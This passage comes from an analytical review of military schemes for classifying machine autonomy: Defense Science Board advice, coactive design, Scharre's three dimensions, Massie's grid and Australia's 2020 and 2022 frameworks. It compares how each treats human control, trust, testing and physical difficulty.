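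The Board also recommended changes to testing. According to the Board, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it went into service, because wartime demand was too urgent. Test ranges also expected vehicles to follow scripted paths. If a vehicle left its path, range staff often stopped the test, and in many cases the safety system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This could happen even to a drone that left its path to avoid a storm. The Board wanted testers to judge whether a system achieved the goal of its mission, even by an unscripted route. It still used the term "level of autonomy" in this advice, which begins "As the level of autonomy increases".

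### Seven myths and the idea of a teammate

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supports the Board's advice. This support is not independent, since one of the article's four authors, David Woods, had sat on the task force, but the article adds arguments that the Board did not make.

Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This is similar to the distinction between what an aircraft can do and what its pilot permits. NASA's early Mars rovers rarely used some of their abilities, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities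 justify.

A single scale cannot rank machines consistently if they differ in both capability and freedom to act. For example, it is not obvious whether a capable rover under close human control is more or less autonomous than a crude landmine that is free to do everything it can.

A machine can have the right amount of freedom and still be hard to work with. Woods uses the phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do not show what they are doing or will do next. Suppose a drone leaves its patrol area to save fuel. If the operator cannot see why, they may waste several minutes looking for a fault, however good the drone's route planning is.

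The article's objection that levels make people think of simultaneous activities as sequential is less persuasive. A scale applied to each function separately need not create that impression, although a model with four stages in a row might encourage it.

Bradshaw and colleagues also explain that better machines may not reduce the human workload, because people use any improvement to do more work or to do it faster. Woods and a co-author call this the "law of stretched systems". The growth in drone patrols from 20 to 85 fits this law well. An air force that needed half as many operators per patrol might fly twice as many patrols.

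Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, apply similar reasoning to what armed forces buy. They reject the beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for staff and training, and point out that operators take on the work of monitoring it. This is a good warning to buyers who expect savings, but monitoring a machine may still take less effort than doing the job by hand. In the 2014 meta-analysis, more automation reduced workload more often than it increased workload.

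### Coactive design: who depends on whom

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) tries to turn the idea that a machine should be a teammate into requirements that engineers can build from. Its method starts with capacity, which means the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A person or machine that lacks part of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage these dependencies in a shared activity.

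Dependencies can be hard or soft. The joint activity cannot go ahead without help if a dependency is hard, while help with a soft dependency is optional but would improve the result. For example, a robot sent to fetch a drink from a refrigerator may have all the necessary skills but too little battery power to get there, so it has a hard dependency on someone to recharge it. If it can find the refrigerator by itself but would get there sooner with directions, its dependency on directions is soft.

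Help can create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs a guide dog to navigate. Once they are a team, the dog also needs the person to tell it where to go. Military software can have the same effect. A program that spots vehicles in drone video saves an analyst hours of watching, but someone now has to check its false alarms and consider what it may have missed.

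Johnson and colleagues argue that managing such relationships requires observability, predictability and directability. Each party must be able to see what matters about the other's state and actions, anticipate what the other will do, and influence it. Designers can then use a table to work out who needs what from whom, and how those needs change if the team does the job another way. A simplified analysis of the ordinary surveillance drone might look like this.

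| Part of the job | Who does it | What help they need or could use | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the stored route | Drone | A warning of a storm ahead | Soft |
| Choosing what to watch | Operator | Pictures from the drone | Hard |
| Identifying a truck | Analyst | A clear view, for which the drone may have to move | Hard |
| Searching hours of video | Analyst | An alert from software when a vehicle moves | Soft |

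Each row suggests something to build. For example, the analyst needs a way to ask for another view of the truck, and the operator needs to know whether the drone has accepted the new route. The drone's separate grades for flying and interpreting pictures do not show that the analyst needs a way to contact the drone.

The analysis takes far more work than assigning a grade, and it applies to one team doing one job. An official with fifty products to sort, or a diplomat drafting a treaty, would find it impractical. Designers also have to decide when to stop, because each remedy can create another dependency.

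Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA contest to encourage the development of robots for disaster work. Twenty-six teams from eight countries competed in three tasks. Johnson and colleagues consider the contest an excellent evaluation of different approaches to design. The contest was demanding, but the teams also differed in their software and their members' skill, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of a design method. A better test would compare two designs for human-robot teamwork using the same people and the same robot.

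### NATO and British work on teaming

The NATO working group HFM-247 also studied human-autonomy teams. NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a technical update for the group, presents a model in which automation communicates with operators in a more human way, in terms of goals, and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations and actions. The aim is for operators to trust the automation only as much as it deserves. They could then focus their supervision where it is most needed.

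Researchers could test this by having the automation give bad advice some of the time. If explanations helped, operators would reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good, rather than simply agreeing more often.

The NASA model is compatible with levels. A machine that recommends a route is at Sheridan's level 4 whether or not it explains its reasons, because the level describes who has the authority to choose. The explanation affects how well that person chooses.

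A review of experiments, also called *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found 76 empirical articles on teams that met its definition. The definition requires a machine with some self-direction and its own role, working interdependently with people towards a shared goal. The reviewers note that much less is known about how these teams succeed than about how human teams do. Somebody also has to judge whether a machine directs itself enough to count, which brings back part of the old problem.

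The British trials provide only limited evidence on teaming. The evidence from QinetiQ's flight trial is one Tornado pilot's opinion that a group of four aircraft was manageable. A coactive designer would also want to know how quickly he noticed changes in the group's plan, and whether he could redirect one aircraft without disrupting the others. Similarly, the reported results of the 2021 planning engine trial do not show whether officers could recognise a bad plan from the engine.

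### Whether the Pentagon followed the advice

Some Pentagon officials did adopt the Board's framework. In March 2015 the Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon "community of interest" for autonomy research, briefed industry on its work and opportunities for companies. It repeated the Board's definition of autonomy and its recommendation to embrace the three views. It also repeated the advice to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, which the Board hoped would let other contractors improve the software later. The briefing is good evidence that research managers still endorsed the framework three years on, but it does not show that anyone had used the framework to approve or reject a design, as the Board had asked.

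The term "levels" remained in use after the report. In 2017 Ilachinski's study for CNA still described the Pentagon as giving unmanned systems "higher levels of autonomy", though it used the phrase loosely and not for a numbered grade. Numbered levels also remained in use outside the Pentagon. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who had briefed the task force on the Air Force's plans for drones, co-wrote the Mitchell Institute's framework with two others ten years after the report appeared. That framework avoids giving the whole aircraft one number but still uses numbered levels in each category. The Board returned to autonomy in 2016 with a different distinction, between software that performs cognitive tasks and machines that move.

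Recent research on teaming also still uses levels. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, combine levels of automation with "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of how people and machines work together. They propose the combination as a shared language for designers. In their view, teams in uncertain and dangerous conditions must be able to change who does which task, and who has control, while remaining safe and accountable.

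Combining levels and patterns makes sense because they describe different things. "Level 5" can specify that a drone needs approval before it acts. A pattern can add who gives the approval, what that person must see first, and who takes over if they are busy. Designers might forget to plan for a busy operator if they had only the level, and might never decide whether the drone has to wait for approval if they had only a general commitment to teamwork.

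## Separating thinking tasks from physical tasks

Three American proposals from 2015 and 2016 replaced the single scale with a few distinctions. One separates a machine's complexity from its relationship to the person in command, and another separates software from machines that move. The third is a grid that also accounts for how predictable a task is. Its inventor used it to work out how much people will trust a machine.

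### Scharre's three dimensions

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, observes in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015) that different writers' levels of autonomy rarely agree. He mentions that the Defense Science Board had already rejected levels. He thinks the confusion arises because people use "autonomy" for three different things: the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates.

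The command relationship is whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. Complexity has three grades, though Scharre admits that there are no clear boundaries between them. "Automatic" machines, such as a trip wire, have simple mechanical responses. "Automated" machines follow more elaborate rules. "Autonomous" machines, such as a robot that taught itself to walk, behave in ways nobody could have predicted directly from their code. The type of decision matters because some decisions are much riskier than others.

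Thermostats show how the dimensions can vary separately. An old mechanical thermostat and a modern one that learns a household's habits can both run the heating while nobody is at home, so they have the same command relationship but differ greatly in complexity. If the learning thermostat needed a person's approval before every change, the command relationship would be different, but the software would be just as complex and the thermostat would still control only the heating.

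| Machine | Command relationship | Complexity | Decision it automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Out of the loop | Automatic | When to stop heating |
| Landmine | Out of the loop | Automatic | When to explode |
| Learning thermostat | Out of the loop | Autonomous | How warm to keep a room |
| Self-driving car | Depends on whether the passenger can take over | Automated | How to drive, but not where to go |

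The last column lists types of decision, such as "when to explode" and "when to stop heating", which have no order unless somebody ranks them by risk, and Scharre does not. He also writes that decisions differ in complexity, so his scheme includes complexity twice, once for the machine and once for the decision. This is useful because the two can differ. Judging whether an approaching person is an enemy soldier is a complex decision, but a landmine is a very simple machine that explodes without making that judgement. A commander should worry about that gap, and a single measure of complexity would hide it.

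In the NATO book he edited with Williams, Scharre renamed the machine's complexity "the sophistication of the machine's decision making". This is an improvement, since a jet engine is complex but decides very little. In the next chapter, Williams objects to earlier scales with several dimensions because a machine's level depends on how the assessor divides up its functions, nobody knows what to do when the levels differ, and the possible combinations multiply. For example, a NASA scale with eight levels for each of the four OODA stages allows 8⁴, or 4,096, profiles.

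Scharre avoids most of this trouble because he does not combine his dimensions into a grade. But his scheme also depends on how the assessor divides the functions. An assessor could treat "flying" as one function or several, and that choice would change the description of an aircraft that lands itself but needs a pilot in bad weather.

Scharre asks whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular job, which he calls "operationally-relevant autonomy". He considers it meaningless to ask when machines will reach "full autonomy". In 2015 he thought that aircraft without a radio link could already carry out surveillance, jam signals or strike preprogrammed fixed targets, but that striking targets of opportunity would require a person in the loop. He thought ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not quite navigate around obstacles and people without a link, while undersea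 vehicles, which have fewer obstacles to avoid, could already complete missions without direct supervision.

These judgements depend heavily on the physical setting, which his three dimensions leave out. A vehicle that copes with an empty seabed could therefore get the same description on all three as one that copes with a crowded street.

### Autonomy at rest and in motion

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) separates the physical from the cognitive, though only into two categories. Autonomy at rest operates in software and includes planning tools and systems that give expert advice. Autonomy in motion has a presence in the physical world and includes robots and self-driving vehicles.

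Like the UK Ministry of Defence, the Board treats autonomy as delegated decision-making within set limits. It adds that the system must devise its own courses of action as well as choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

Amazon is the Board's main example of a business that uses both kinds of autonomy. For autonomy at rest, it had software that recommended books based on customer data, which made up for lacking a traditional bookseller's knowledge of regular customers' tastes. For autonomy in motion, it had a packing line that ran without people, and in 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, a maker of mobile warehouse robots, after its warehouses had become a bottleneck.

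The military projects the Board recommends divide in the same way. Software that quickly extracts intelligence from captured data or responds to a cyber attack is at rest. Undersea vehicles that lay or clear mines are in motion.

The distinction is best justified because it makes officials notice software, which Clough's scale and ALFUS largely leave out. For example, planning an air campaign often takes several days, as staff work from objectives to targets to a final plan. The Board expects software to suggest changes much faster as new information comes in. An air force that thought of autonomy only as a property of drones could overlook such software.

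The distinction, however, is between systems with and without a body, which is not quite the same as separating thinking from physical work. The Board describes robotics as adding sensors, moving parts and mobility to an intelligent system. A self-driving vehicle therefore does much the same kind of thinking as software at rest, but also moves.

The distinction also does not show how dangerous a system is or how much authority it has. The Board imagines software that controls a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses". This software would be classed as at rest even though it could attack an enemy without human approval, while a warehouse robot that carries shelves would be classed as in motion.

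Some of the Board's examples also fit its definition poorly. One is software that monitors more than 1,200 card payments a second and identifies fraud within 10 milliseconds. The software sorts payments into suspicious and normal ones, but it does not seem to put together different courses of action.

### Massie's grid

In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force pilot then on exchange at US Air Force headquarters, adds a second axis to the Board's distinction between mental and physical tasks. He agrees that the distinction is important, but thinks that the setting and the enemy's reactions matter more.

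The vertical axis of his grid runs from manual tasks, which he equates with autonomy in motion, to mental tasks, which he equates with autonomy at rest. The horizontal axis runs from unique tasks to repetitive ones. A repetitive task has the same setting and required result each time, as on a production line. A task is unique if the setting changes unpredictably or each occasion calls for a different result. Combat is usually near the unique end because the enemy reacts. The examples in this version of the grid come from his article.

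| | Unique | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Suggesting new plans as a battle unfolds | Analysing long-term trends |
| Manual | Fighting alongside a crewed aircraft | Moving supplies at a base |

Massie derives trust and supervision from the horizontal axis alone:

1. Autonomy means delegating decisions, and people delegate most to those they consider most capable.
2. In an unfamiliar, changing setting, people are less certain that the machine will succeed.
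3. They therefore trust it less.
4. They therefore supervise it more closely.
5. In the extreme case they control every action. When they are confident, they can command instead, which means setting the task and leaving the method to the machine.

He compares this to a flying instructor, who gives a new student direct orders and relaxes control as the student gains experience. His example of close control is the Reaper, which its crew fly remotely in uncertain conditions. An airliner's autopilot, which pilots instruct and then monitor, is at the other extreme.

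Even wartime tasks can be predictable. Massie suggests that in a major war, commanders could let a Patriot air-defence battery detect, assess and engage threats by itself within an area they had cleared of friendly aircraft. This example suggests the best defence of the grid, which is that commanders can change a task's position on it. Clearing the area makes the outcome more certain and moves the task towards the repetitive end without changing the machine. The grid can therefore help commanders see how to change a mission so that they can safely delegate it. But the Board warns that armed forces often have to operate in environments they cannot change. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which shows how dangerous such delegation could be if the area were not really clear.

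### The five kinds of system in the third offset

Massie designed the grid partly to improve on a list by Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary. Work was promoting the "third offset", a strategy to deter Russia and China without matching the size of their forces. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on tactical nuclear weapons, and the second, from 1975, on precision-guided ones. The third would rely on combining people and machines. The Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, the transcript of a 2015 speech, gives Work's five "building blocks".

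| Kind of system | Work's examples | Massie's description |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Defence against cyber attacks, electronic attacks and very fast missiles | Wholly mental, with minimal supervision |
| Human-machine collaboration | The F-35 fighter, which analyses data and displays the results in the pilot's helmet | Largely mental, with a person turning data into action |
| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics and combat apps | Similar results to collaboration, but with more hardware and closer to the fighting |
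| Human-machine combat teaming | Crewed and uncrewed systems working together | Physical cooperation on the battlefield, with some supervision |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Physical action against a reacting enemy, without human input |

Massie criticises the list for sorting tasks by whether they are mental or manual and ignoring how unpredictable they are. Taking the enemy into account, he concludes that armed forces can already benefit from the first three kinds, and that teaming and autonomous weapons offer the most benefit but also the most risk. He recommends concentrating on teaming to find out which missions people can delegate completely and which still need a person to make the final decision.

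This is sensible advice, but it is hard to place each kind of system on the grid. Massie treats learning machines as wholly mental, yet Work wanted them to help stop missiles arriving at Mach 6, which usually means firing something at the missiles. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation* reports that Work also described missile defence, along with robotics and unmanned systems, as "assisted human ops". *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (2015), a news report of another speech, says he called for weapons that "learn" in real time and operate autonomously, which combines the first item on his list with the last.

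The overlap doesn't harm Work's plan, since he wanted to connect all five kinds on a single network, but it is a problem when someone plots them as separate points. Massie himself writes that autonomous weapons draw on the other four, so some of the five are components and others are complete systems.

### From predictable outcomes to trust

Massie presents the link between certainty and trust as a deduction and calls part of it "intuitive". He gives examples but no measurements, and several cases do not fit it.

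Much of a Reaper's flight is about as predictable as an airliner's, yet Massie puts the two aircraft at opposite ends of the axis. The Board complained in 2012 that the armed services underused software for automatic take-off and landing, which are among the most repetitive parts of any flight. Habit and past buying decisions may explain this underuse better than uncertainty does. Massie could reply that the Reaper's whole mission is uncertain even if the flying is not, but he designed the grid to classify tasks rather than missions.

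The Defense Science Board notes that many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the flight computer was operating toward a different goal from the crew's. For example, the crew might be trying to continue an approach while the computer was carrying out a go-around. Automation can therefore be unsafe to rely on even for a familiar task in a fairly predictable setting, such as landing an airliner.

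The Board calls trust "complex and multidimensional" and lists other obstacles to it, such as a machine using different sensors from the people it works with, or failing to detect that it is outside its design limits. A machine with either problem could work well for months in a predictable setting and lead people to trust it more than they should.

People may also delegate to a machine they do not trust. If a missile is seconds away, an operator may be very unsure what the defensive system will do and still have no time to supervise it. In the NATO book, Scharre argues that automated decisions can be worse than human ones if their speed gives enough of an advantage. Massie accepts a similar argument for cyber defence. In these cases, how much people delegate depends on how much time they have, a factor his grid does not include.

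The consequences of a mistake, which were so important in deciding whether a computer could release chaff or bombs without being asked, are also missing. Amazon cannot be certain that a customer will like a book, but nobody needs to check each recommendation.

Researchers could test Massie's deduction by giving trained crews the same machine in more and less predictable settings and recording how often they intervened. They would have to keep the machine's success rate the same, so that crews were not just reacting to more failures. They could then vary the time available and the seriousness of a mistake. If these affected intervention more than predictability did, the horizontal axis would be a poor guide to how people behave. It could still be good advice, since people probably should supervise a machine more closely where it is more likely to fail.

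### Three kinds of difficulty on one axis

The horizontal axis combines how much the required result varies, how much the setting changes, and whether an enemy reacts. These often go together in war, but not always.

| Task | Required result | Setting | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the board game Go | Different moves in every game | The board and rules never change | Reacts to every move |
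| Loading supplies at a safe base | Changes with each order | Stable | Absent |
| Searching rubble after an earthquake | Always to find survivors | Changes as the rubble shifts | Absent |

Massie mentions a match in which a human expert won one game against AlphaGo, Google's Go program. He concludes that a human genius can defeat an expert machine in a single crucial encounter. The lesson is about opponents rather than settings, because the setting of a Go match is highly repetitive.

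The three difficulties also call for different remedies, so an engineer who knows only that a task is "unique" cannot tell which to try. Better sensors may help a robot in shifting rubble, but they may not help a program whose opponent has found a weakness in its strategy. The Board recommends addressing such weaknesses with red teams, independent groups that attack a design as an enemy would, at every stage of development.

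Cyber defence shows the problem most clearly. Massie wants learning machines to do it with minimal supervision, so by his reasoning its outcome should be fairly certain. But the Board says that intelligent opponents rarely try to defeat the technology in commercial fields, and it names cyberspace as the notorious exception. By that measure, cyber defence belongs near the unique end and needs close supervision.

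### Decisions inside physical tasks

The vertical axis is difficult to apply because most physical tasks involve decisions. A drone that dodges a missile has to detect it, predict its path, choose a turn and make the turn. The task counts as manual because it ends in movement, although choosing the turn may be the hardest part.

Massie's best answer is that the axis concerns what the machine produces, not how it works. Software that suggests a route is mental because it produces advice, while a drone that flies the same route is manual because it produces movement, even if both run the same program. This version of the distinction is useful in practice because somebody has to act on advice before it has any effect, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

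That safeguard can be missing from thinking tasks and present in physical ones. Software that responds to a cyber attack by itself may do damage before anyone can check its response, though nothing physical moves. If a sentry gun has to wait for permission to fire, a person can still stop a bad shot. Whether anyone can catch the mistake depends on the command relationship, which Scharre treats as a separate dimension. A buyer would learn more by recording whether each function produces advice, a change in a computer system or physical movement, and whether a person can stop it in time.

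Kaushal and colleagues' distinction between cognitive "collaboration" and physical "teaming" is just as hard to draw. Work's example of the F-35 does not fit it neatly, because the aircraft helps its pilot think during a physical fight. The surveillance drone is also hard to classify, since software that moved it to get a clearer view of a truck would be interpreting the scene by flying the aircraft.

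## Australia's grid of machine reasoning and human control

In 2020 the Australian Defence Force published a grid with one axis for how a machine reasons and another for how much control a person keeps over it. These axes roughly match two of Scharre's three dimensions, the machine's sophistication and its command relationship. The grid developed from three classes that the Army had used in 2018, and in 2022 the Army turned it back into a single scale.

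### The Army's three classes

The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) covers the range from remote control to full autonomy. Like Williams and Scharre, it warns that the phrase "autonomous platform" can mislead, because autonomy usually belongs to one system or sub-system on board. It suggests considering how much people contribute, how much discretion the machine has, and which part of the system is automatic.

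The strategy also used three classes: automatic, autonomic and autonomous. In physiology, "autonomic" describes processes such as the heartbeat, which continue without conscious attention. In Australian military use, autonomic machines fall between automatic machines, which follow a fixed program, and autonomous machines, which find their own way to a goal. The Army expected automatic and autonomic control to improve its equipment before full autonomy became available, and thought that full autonomy might not always be the best choice.

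In *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, a paper on the Army's professional forum, Milani objects that the classes are "difficult to specify clearly". He thinks they go into too much detail about how engineers achieve autonomy and not enough about which tasks the machine takes over. His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It reacts to its surroundings by simple rules, which suggests a low class, but Milani considers it highly autonomous at cleaning floors because it copes well with a changing room and needs little human help.

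He proposed a scale for armed robots instead, which he adapted from the carmakers' levels.

| Level | What the machine does | Who decides to shoot | How often a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself | Person | Constantly |
| 1 | Helps the crew with the controls | Person | Constantly |
| 2 | Finds its way locally and carries out techniques that a person selects | Machine finds the target, person approves | Every few minutes |
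| 3 | Carries out tactical tasks that a person specifies | Machine, within preset limits | Every few tens of minutes |
| 4 | Puts tasks in order to achieve a mission, in some scenarios | Machine, as the task allows | Every few hours |
| 5 | Does the same in all scenarios | Machine, as the mission allows | Every few tens of hours |

This scale makes it easy to see that people stop approving each shot between levels 2 and 3. But each level combines several functions. A robot that plans its own tasks but waits for permission to fire is at level 4 for its decisions and level 2 for its targeting, and Milani accepts that one system may contain aspects of several levels. He also sets no performance standards, so two robots could both be at level 3 even if one shot the wrong target far more often.

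### The grid and its four categories

Milani had submitted his paper to the Defence Force team drafting a concept for all the services. The team listed the paper among its references but kept the three classes and added a fourth for remotely controlled machines. Vine (2020), a squadron leader and the concept's lead author, set out the grid in *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*.

The vertical, "technical" axis has four steps: remote operation, pre-programmed behaviour, task-based reasoning and goal-based reasoning. A machine with task-based reasoning does a job the way people have specified, while one with goal-based reasoning works out its own method. For instance, a commander might tell a task-based drone to photograph three bridges, and a goal-based drone to find out whether the enemy can cross the river.

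The horizontal "control" axis runs from full human control, through a person in the loop and a person on the loop, to "human starts the loop", Vine's term for a person out of the loop. The Army's 2018 strategy had called this "off the loop". The new term usefully draws attention to the person who sets the limits and starts the machine, but it also applies to a soldier who lays a mine.

The four categories come with examples.

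| Category | How the machine works | Example | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Can do little without its operator | Bomb-disposal robot | Controls all its behaviour from a safe distance |
| Automatic | Responds by fixed, deterministic rules | Air defence in certain self-defence modes | Can override it |
| Autonomic | Does tasks that people define, within guidelines, and responds probabilistically | Image tagging on social media | Can monitor the tags and correct them |
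| Autonomous | Works out how to reach a goal and can change its methods | AlphaZero, as the nearest case | Supplies the rules of the game |

The air defence system engages any target that meets preset criteria unless an operator stops it. The image tagger calculates whether a photograph contains a known face, adds the person's name, and uses new photographs to improve later matches. AlphaZero, a successor to the AlphaGo program, started with only the rules of board games such as chess and Go and taught itself to play. It reached a high standard within four hours and found strategies that human players had not considered. Even so, Vine thinks that perhaps no existing system fully meets his definition of "autonomous".

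According to a note under the examples, they are "the opinion of the author" and should not be treated as authoritative. This caution is justified, because the diagram appears to place the Roomba with the autonomic systems, although by Milani's account it follows simple rules, which would make it automatic.

The category names carry less information than the grid. The grid has sixteen cells, with four steps on each axis, but the definitions of automatic, autonomic and autonomous depend almost entirely on the technical axis. An autonomic system, for instance, may need human input to finish its job or may run without supervision, so an officer who hears only that a weapon is "autonomic" does not know whether anyone has to approve its shots.

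### One aircraft in several cells

Vine also applies the grid to the parts of an imaginary aircraft. A person supervises its take-off and landing. During the mission it receives goals and decides for itself where to fly. Its sensors sort targets by comparing them with a database. An operator can correct the results, and the system learns from the corrections. The aircraft prepares its weapons but waits for a person to confirm each attack.

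If the radio link fails, the aircraft does not attack. It also limits its own learning, because nobody can check whether it has identified targets correctly and mistakes could bias its later judgements. The aircraft therefore has less freedom in these two functions without the link, unlike a weapon designed to continue alone. Vine advises care when jamming enemy machines, because cutting the link might switch a machine into a mode that is harder to counter.

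Designers largely determine how high a function sits on the grid, while commanders choose its position from left to right according to the mission and the risk. Vine requires machines to work under several levels of human control so that commanders have this choice. The grid therefore shows both what a machine can do and what it is permitted to do, which is an improvement on Clough's scale and PACT.

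### When new software changes the class

The boundary between automatic and autonomic causes problems because it depends on how the software reaches its answer. Suppose a ship's gun fires at any object approaching above a certain speed, unless the operator overrides it. Engineers replace the speed rule with a program trained on radar recordings, which fires when it calculates a 95 per cent chance that the object is a missile. The gun does the same job and the operator has the same few seconds to stop it, but its classification changes from automatic to autonomic.

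It is not certain that the system has moved on the grid. A trained program can calculate a probability and still give the same answer whenever it receives the same radar track. Its calculation is then probabilistic and its output deterministic, but Vine's definitions treat these as alternatives. Milani reports that almost all robots use probabilistic methods to estimate their own position, which makes classification harder still. If any such calculation counts, a robot that patrols a fixed route is autonomic; otherwise, assessors need a rule for deciding which calculations count.

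The best argument for the boundary comes from testing. The Defence Force tested machines by giving them a set of stimuli and confirming that they responded as designed. According to Vine, this suits automatic systems but not the other two classes. Testers can verify an autonomic system's algorithm, but its results may change as its data change. They can confirm an autonomous system's goal, but may not understand its method, which may also change. For a tester, the gun's new software is therefore a good reason to put the gun in a new class.

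But testers need to know whether behaviour can change after the test, and probability is a poor guide to that. Vine would put the gun's new program in the same class whether engineers freeze it or let it keep learning at sea. Testers can repeat their trials and expect the same results if the program is frozen, but if it keeps learning, they face the problem that led Ilachinski to call for repeated certification.

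The problem will grow if units change their own software. West, Keene and colleagues argue in the Australian Army's journal that the side that adapts faster has the advantage in war, and that this now applies to machines as well as people. A robot that soldiers modify between missions could change class several times in a campaign while doing the same work.

### What the grid leaves out about physical difficulty

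Vine explains the phrase "robotic and autonomous systems" by linking "robotic" to the physical side of a system and "autonomous" to the cognitive side. This distinction is very close to the physical and cognitive axes used in this report, but the grid grades only the cognitive side and human control.

The bomb-disposal robot is at the bottom of the technical axis, although it may have to climb stairs and cross rubble. AlphaZero, which has no body and plays on a board where it can see everything, is at the top. Vine acknowledges that AlphaZero's surroundings are highly structured, but his grid has no axis for recording this.

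Milani gives examples of what such an axis would need to cover. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, have difficulty detecting glass. Wire and ditches stop light vehicles. Without satellite navigation, an automated landing craft would struggle to find its position on the open ocean, because many techniques that work on land do not work there. A supply robot that plans its own route under a soldier's supervision would be in the same cell of the grid on a parade ground as in a street of shop windows, although in the street it might fail to detect a window and drive through it.

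Physical difficulty enters the concept indirectly, because Vine makes the method of control depend on the platform, mission and environment. A commander might keep a robot under full human control in a ruined town and let it run freely on a base. But the robot's position on the control axis would not show why. It could be in the same cell because the terrain is difficult, the software is poor or the rules of engagement are strict, and only poor software is a programming problem.

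### Human command, machine control

Vine follows a 2019 Australian concept in separating command from control, which military writers usually treat together. Command means deciding what forces must accomplish, and he reserves it for people. Control means deciding how they accomplish it, which either people or machines may do. For example, a commander could order a group of drones to watch a harbour and leave them to divide up the patrol.

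This rule is helpful for a harbour patrol, but the line between "what" and "how" depends on rank. If an admiral orders a force to close a strait, choosing which ships to attack is part of how the force does it. For a captain ordered to attack a particular ship, the target is part of what he must accomplish. If a machine replaced the captain and took orders directly from the admiral, the choice of target could pass from command, which only people may exercise, to control, which a machine may exercise, without anyone breaking the rule.

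Vine's main safeguard is that commanders stay responsible. They must receive technical advice on how the machine works and enough information about the risks to decide how closely to control it. In one of his examples, software proposes plans for an operation, and staff officers adjust them before authorising the software to issue the orders. But he expects some future attacks to happen too fast for people to weigh the options, so that some systems will have to decide at machine speed. Commanders would then have to exercise their judgement earlier, when choosing where and when to switch the system on.

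*From Tools to Teammates*, a research paper for the Army that draws on interviews with serving officers, argues that plans for human-machine teaming depend on soldiers' choices as well as on what the machines can do. If officers distrust a system, they may keep approving every action long after the designers consider this unnecessary.

### The simpler wording of 2022

The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) adopts the Defence Force's scheme but summarises it in one column of levels.

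| Level | Short description | What the machine does | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Human dependent | Works parts of the platform, such as the brakes | Full control |
| Automatic | Self-operating | Completes pre-programmed actions | In the loop |
| Autonomic | Self-managing | Interprets information to achieve individual tasks | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Self-governing | Plans several tasks to reach a goal | Starts the loop |

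The wording is much easier to use. "Actions", "tasks" and "goals" describe what the machine achieves, which addresses part of Milani's objection, and the table does not mention probability. A change in software would be less likely to move the ship's gun into a different class.

The drawback is that each level now has only one human role. Vine's air defence system is automatic with a person on the loop, but the 2022 table pairs "automatic" with a person in the loop. A mine is also automatic, and a person only starts its loop, but in the table only the most sophisticated machines have that arrangement. The table also leaves out a drone that plans a whole mission but needs a person's approval before it fires. Such a drone would be autonomous with a person in the loop, much like Vine's imaginary aircraft. The Army may have meant to show only typical pairings, but a planner who reads the table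 literally could assume that more sophisticated machines must have less supervision.

The strategy also classes a platform as fully autonomous only if all its sub-systems are autonomous and an autonomous supervisory system controls them. A car with automatic parking does not qualify, because a fully autonomous car would also have to decide when to park. The rule stops manufacturers from advertising a vehicle as fully autonomous because of one autonomous component. But it could also falsely reassure people, because a drone that selected and attacked targets alone would not count as fully autonomous if it landed by a fixed program.

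When buying equipment, the Army cares more about finding the right level of autonomy for each role than about reaching the highest one. The strategy cites a plan to spend A$7–11 billion over a decade on uncrewed platforms for the Army's brigades, and notes that optionally crewed vehicles could add numbers quickly without advanced autonomy.

### Australian writing in 2025 and 2026

Five years after the 2020 concept, ASPI, an Australian defence and security think tank, argues in *Aligning for advantage* (2025) that Australia cannot afford to get the numbers it needs by adding crewed platforms, especially with a small workforce. ASPI wants Defence to change how it buys autonomous systems and to update its guidance and concepts.

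The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) uses a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which AI systems differ in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The definition sets no numbered levels, but it lists adaptiveness separately from autonomy. That would help with the ship's gun, because an assessor could record that the program keeps learning without having to say that the gun does more on its own.

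*Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, a 2026 trade-press article from Defence Connect, classifies uses of AI by level of warfare, from a single weapon's electronics to national strategy, and by a hierarchy that rises from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. The levels of warfare add something like echelon, which Vine's 2020 grid lacks. A program that sorts radar signals and one that advises a cabinet could occupy the same cell on Vine's grid, but they would be far apart in this classification.

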